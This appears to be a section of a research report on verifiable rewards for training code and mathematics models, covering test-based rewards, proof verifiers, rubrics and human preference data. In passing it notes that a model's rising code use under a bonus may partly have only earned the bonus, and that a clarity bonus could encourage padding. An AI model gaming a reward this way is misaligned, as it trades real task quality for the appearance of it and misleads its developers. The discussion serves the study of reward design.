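Xu and colleagues tested the method on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. For each problem, the model wrote 1,000 programs, ran them on the public tests in the problem description, and submitted ten to a hidden set of tests. A 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model solved 15.2% of the problems after supervised fine-tuning and 22.4% after PPO with the test-based reward. That rise is a better measure of what the reward added than the paper's headline comparison with AlphaCode, a different model with 41 billion parameters that scored 16.4% and wrote C++ as well as Python.

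Larger models gained more. On APPS, which Wen and colleagues also used, the 34-billion-parameter model's score rose from 38.6% to 44.4% on introductory problems, from 10.1% to 18.0% on interview problems and from 3.9% to 9.1% on competition problems. The 13-billion-parameter model improved by less, and the 7-billion-parameter model got slightly worse at all three levels.

Accurate verdicts did not always improve the models either. The team also used test results to sort programs into better and worse ones for several rounds of DPO. On APPS, all three sizes of model scored lower than they had after SFT, and the largest solved only 3.2% of the CodeContests problems. After one round of DPO on ready-made correct and incorrect programs, it solved none and wrote many meaningless snippets. Xu and colleagues attribute DPO's weakness to the mismatch between its training pairs and what the model itself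 writes.

With the same reward but small batches and without the team's other adjustments, PPO cut the largest model's score on introductory problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. The training method may therefore also have contributed to the flat mathematics score of ChatGLM's PPO version.

### Results in mathematics

Verifiable rewards became widespread with the first reasoning models. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 among the systems that made reinforcement learning central to reasoning, and gives automatic checking as one reason. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, DeepSeek started with a base model and used reinforcement learning to find and strengthen effective ways of reasoning. This reduced the need for example answers written or chosen in advance.

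Luo and colleagues report scores after each training stage, so the effect of the reward can be separated from that of supervised training. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on about 300,000 worked solutions that included code. They then trained it with the verifiable reward on 42,000 problems, having removed any that the fine-tuned model solved eight times out of eight. The table shows accuracy on the 2025 AIME for this model and two others.

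| Starting model | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 34.8% | 48.1% | 13.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.2% | 84.7% | 12.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.5% | 86.4% | 5.9 |

The 2025 AIME has only 30 problems, so 12.5 points is about four problems. The team ran each model 32 times per problem, which removes most of the luck in individual answers but not in the choice of problems. The same model's score on the 2024 AIME also rose, from 78.4% to 89.8%, which makes a chance result less likely.

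Running code explains part of the improvement. In a smaller experiment, the team trained two copies of the 8-billion-parameter model on 20,000 solutions each, one set with code and one in plain text. Reinforcement learning then raised the 2025 score from 53.3% to 67.5% with code and from 49.2% to 57.5% without it. The plain-text model also needed about 1,600 training steps, compared with 400 for the model with code. Its gain of 8.3 points is better evidence of the reward's effect because running code did not contribute to it.

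*A Practical Two-Stage Recipe for Mathematical LLMs* (2025) reports a less favourable result for a method that relies on supervised training for accuracy and uses reinforcement learning mainly to shorten solutions. When the team applied reinforcement learning directly to a 14-billion-parameter model, solutions became shorter but accuracy on the AIME fell. Ten passes of supervised training beforehand raised accuracy, and reinforcement learning then raised it further. A verifiable reward can work poorly if developers combine it with another goal or apply it before the model has had enough supervised training.

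### When the check is wrong

A test suite can pass a wrong program or fail a correct one. The assertion that required [1, 1] where the correct result was [1] would do both if a developer used it as a training test, because it would reward only programs that leave repeated numbers in. Reference answers can be wrong too, as NVIDIA found in MT-Bench.

Wrong programs that pass do the most damage on hard problems. Let s be the share of attempts that are correct and f the share of wrong attempts that pass the check. If every correct attempt passes,

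share of rewarded attempts that are wrong = (1 − s)f / (s + (1 − s)f)

Suppose f, the share of wrong attempts that pass the tests, is 15%. If the model solves a problem half the time, 13% of rewarded attempts are wrong. This rises to 57% if it solves the problem one time in ten, and 94% if it solves it one time in a hundred. Wrong attempts that pass earn the same reward as correct ones, so a test suite that works well on easy problems may mostly reinforce mistakes on hard ones. Wen and colleagues saw the effect of a weak check when they rewarded programs for passing only two easy tests.

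A correct final answer can also come from bad reasoning. Luo and colleagues reproduce an AIME geometry problem in which the length of a line is 100/13. The contest asks for the sum of the numerator and denominator, 113, because a whole number is easy to check. A solution that gets 109/4 would earn the same reward, even though a line that long would not fit in the circle in the problem. Such a coincidence is rare, but a model can also reach the right answer by guessing from a pattern or by making two errors that cancel. Dekoninck and colleagues found that many of o3's correct answers came with flawed proofs.

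Faulty steps can also enter through the example solutions. Luo and colleagues built their examples by having one AI model add code to existing solutions and guess what the code would print. They then replaced the guesses with the real output and had another model check whether the two agreed. Its instructions treated numbers as equal if they differed by no more than 1, so a guess of 6 could count as matching a real result of 7. The team removed solutions with a wrong final answer, but this can't catch an inconsistency in the middle of a solution whose final answer is right.

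### Checking each step

Developers can reward the steps of a solution as well as its answer. They collect solutions, have someone mark each step as right or wrong, and train a model to predict the marks. That model can then reward new solutions or choose the best of several. PRM800K, a public collection of steps marked by people, is a standard source of such labels, but marking steps by hand is slow.

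*LeanPRM* (2026) replaces the human markers with Lean, a program that accepts a proof written in its formal language only if every step follows from what came before. The team used Lean to label every step of 10,634 proofs written in ordinary language, then trained verifiers on the labels. The verifiers read ordinary language, so Lean is needed only to build the training data. With the same training method and budget, they beat verifiers trained on PRM800K's human labels on four of five benchmarks and were better at picking the best proof from several.

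This result does not show that Lean marks steps better than people do. The two sets of verifiers were trained on different solutions, so part of the advantage may come from training on proofs. The four external benchmarks are stronger evidence than the fifth, which came from the same process and the same Claude models as the training data. The Lean-trained verifiers must have done better on at least three of those four. The wrong steps also came from Claude's mistakes, so the verifiers may be worse at catching other kinds of error.

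*Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) uses formal checking during reinforcement learning on logic problems stated in words. The model first reasons freely, then writes a structured proof. Each step lists the earlier facts it uses, its conclusion and the rule of logic that connects them. For example, if every whale is a mammal and Moby is a whale, a valid step would cite both facts and conclude that Moby is a mammal. The last step must reach the model's chosen answer. Because the reward depends on the proof, guessing the right answer is not enough.

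Formal checking means raters don't have to judge whether each step follows. People still have to check that the formal version means the same as the original question, because a flawless proof of the wrong statement would pass. Formal checking also suits logic puzzles, which break down easily into steps that each use one rule, better than mathematicians' written proofs, which may skip hundreds of such steps.

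### Verifiers for written proofs

Most proofs are written only in ordinary language. *ProofVerifier* (2026) notes that automatic rewards work best when the final answer is easy to check, and that a proof is harder to reward because the whole argument has to hold. Several teams have therefore trained AI models to check proofs.

For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), DeepSeek trained a verifier to read a problem and a proof, summarise any faults, and score the proof. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a sound proof with minor errors or missing details scores 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap scores 0. The team wrote this marking scheme, had mathematical experts score sample proofs from different areas of mathematics, and then trained the verifier with reinforcement learning. The verifier can mark far more proofs than the experts could, but its standard of a good proof comes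 from the experts.

*ProofVerifier* tries to reduce this dependence. Because fully human-labelled collections such as Dekoninck's are expensive to extend, the team built a large set of proofs and verdicts automatically and had people audit it. The proofs come from varied sources, prompts and models, which should expose the verifier to more kinds of error than *LeanPRM*'s Claude-written mistakes do. Auditing takes less work than grading every proof, but an auditor can miss the same subtle errors as a grader.

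An AI verifier used to reward a model can accept wrong answers, as a faulty test can. Suppose a verifier judges 90.8% of proofs correctly, as GPT-5 did in an evaluation by Dekoninck and colleagues, and makes errors equally often on correct and incorrect proofs. Suppose also that the model in training writes a correct proof in one attempt out of ten. Then 9.1% of all attempts are correct proofs that the verifier accepts and 8.3% are wrong proofs that it accepts, so nearly half the accepted proofs are wrong.

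If three such verifiers all had to accept a proof, and their errors were independent, fewer than 1% of the accepted proofs would be wrong, but they would also reject about a quarter of the correct ones. AI models tend to make the same errors, so the real benefit would be smaller.

### Rubrics and written guides

Some answers, such as a plan for a piece of software, have no formal proof or fixed result. One way to reward them is to have an AI judge mark each answer against a rubric, which is a list of criteria. People can write the rubric, or a model can generate one for each question.

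Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Rubrics* that generated rubrics often made judges worse. Qwen3-8B chose the best answer on 57.0% of the *RewardBench 2* questions without a rubric and 50.6% with one it had written itself. The stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash barely changed, scoring 68.3% without a rubric and 68.7% with its own.

Yue and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to classify a sample of Qwen3-8B's failures. The most common faults were missing criteria (34.2%) and misaligned or overly rigid criteria (24.1%). They attribute these mainly to the model writing the rubric before it sees the answers. For example, a rubric that requires a proof to treat two cases separately would penalise a neater proof that covers both at once.

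Mathematics was a partial exception. Rubrics written by DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised the mathematics scores of three judges, including itself, by 3 to 6 points. The test had only 83 mathematics questions, so the gain was two to five questions.

Yue and colleagues propose a reusable guide for each subject instead of a new rubric for each question. They give a judge model 100 questions from the subject, and a stronger model compares the judge's verdicts with the correct ones. The stronger model then drafts several procedures for comparing answers, keeps those that work best on the 100 questions, and adds principles for particular situations. With the guide, Qwen3-8B's score on the remaining mathematics questions rose from 59.0% to 71.5%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rose from 70.7% to 84.7%, and a guide written by a simpler process still raised it to 83.5%.

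These gains are larger than those from rubrics, but the guides came from the same benchmark as the test questions and may reflect its quirks as well as good judgement. The published scores also omit one of the benchmark's six areas, Ties, which measures whether a judge treats equally good answers alike.

Someone had to establish the 100 correct verdicts, so human judgement still plays a part. Yue and colleagues also exempt rubrics that people write for specialised benchmarks from their criticism, because these can improve evaluation.

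### What human preference is still good for

Known answers and tests can't show which of two correct solutions is easier to follow or which of two working programs is more pleasant to maintain. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, solutions grew from about 24,000 to 30,000 tokens during training, and the reward did not favour readable explanations. Human judgements are also still necessary for interface design, since the AI judges that Chi and colleagues tested often failed to predict which website people would choose.

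Mokhova and colleagues collected this kind of preference for Python code. They first asked 25 software engineers whether commenting, complexity, modularity and readability mattered in their work. The engineers broadly agreed that all four mattered, but said their importance also depended on the project and the employer. Three experts then rated each pair of snippets on a six-point scale, from strongly preferring one to strongly preferring the other. The scale had no neutral option because people tend to drift towards it, so the data can't show how often the experts had no preference. Experts who chose a slight preference often wrote down their reasons.

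The experts disagreed widely. On a scale from 0 to 5, two experts who rated the same pair differed by 1.74 points on average, compared with 1.94 for ratings picked at random. The gap was 1.49 for readability but 1.93 for commenting, so one expert's taste in comments barely predicted another's. A reward model trained on the pooled verdicts would learn a compromise that might suit few of the experts. Learning these preferences separately for each user or project would make more sense.

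AI models were poor substitutes for the experts. Mokhova and colleagues asked 13 models to choose between two styles described in words, then between two programs written in those styles. GPT-5 mini's choices matched only 25% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5's 27%. Some of the more consistent models favoured options because of their position. Qwen3-8B never kept its original choice when the team swapped the order of the options.

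Even these preferences have some connection to correctness. The complexity pairs differed in how fast a program's time or memory use grows with the size of its input, which is a matter of fact. Some experts judged the worst case and others the average case. In some of the pairs the team examined closely, GPT-5 mini chose the less efficient program because it looked simpler. An expert's preference about efficiency can therefore rest on a mistake, which is seldom true of a preference about comments.

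### Should preference be confined to style?

One position is that developers should use human preference only for qualities like clarity and readability, and automated checks for everything else. Raters miss many errors, and training on their verdicts can make errors harder to see. Automated checks take almost no effort to repeat, and an answer's length or layout doesn't affect their results.

The AgentMath reward shows how correctness checks and human preferences could be combined. It gives a bonus for running code only when the answer is correct. A developer could add a clarity bonus under the same condition, using a reward model trained on preferences between pairs of correct solutions. A wrong solution would still earn nothing, however well written. Pairs of correct solutions are common, so there would be plenty of comparisons to train on.

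A bonus can also distort behaviour. The code bonus grows with the number of times a solution runs code, up to a limit. During training, the average rose from 27 runs per problem to 31, and the use of code rose from 70% to 95%. Some of that increase probably helped solve problems, but some may have only earned the bonus. A clarity bonus could similarly encourage padding, unless the comparisons behind it controlled for length.

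The opposing position is that experts with enough time and help can still reward reasoning, and that on the hardest problems there may be no alternative. If a model solves a problem one time in a hundred, about 92% of its groups of eight solutions contain no success, so a pass-or-fail check gives no guidance on those groups. An expert could still recognise which failed attempts had found the key idea. New proofs and large software designs have no reference answer. The trained verifiers also depend on experts, who scored or audited the examples they learned from. Tools and AI critiques can help raters find errors they would otherwise miss.

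Experts can judge answers without comparing them side by side. DeepSeek's experts marked each proof separately against a shared scheme, so anyone can check the scheme to see why two proofs got the same mark. Comparison adds information only when it separates proofs that would get the same mark, such as when both are wrong but one is closer to a solution. How much it adds depends on whether experts agree about partial progress. In *GTBench*, experts agreed only moderately when grading finished arguments, which is probably easier than ranking two failed ones.
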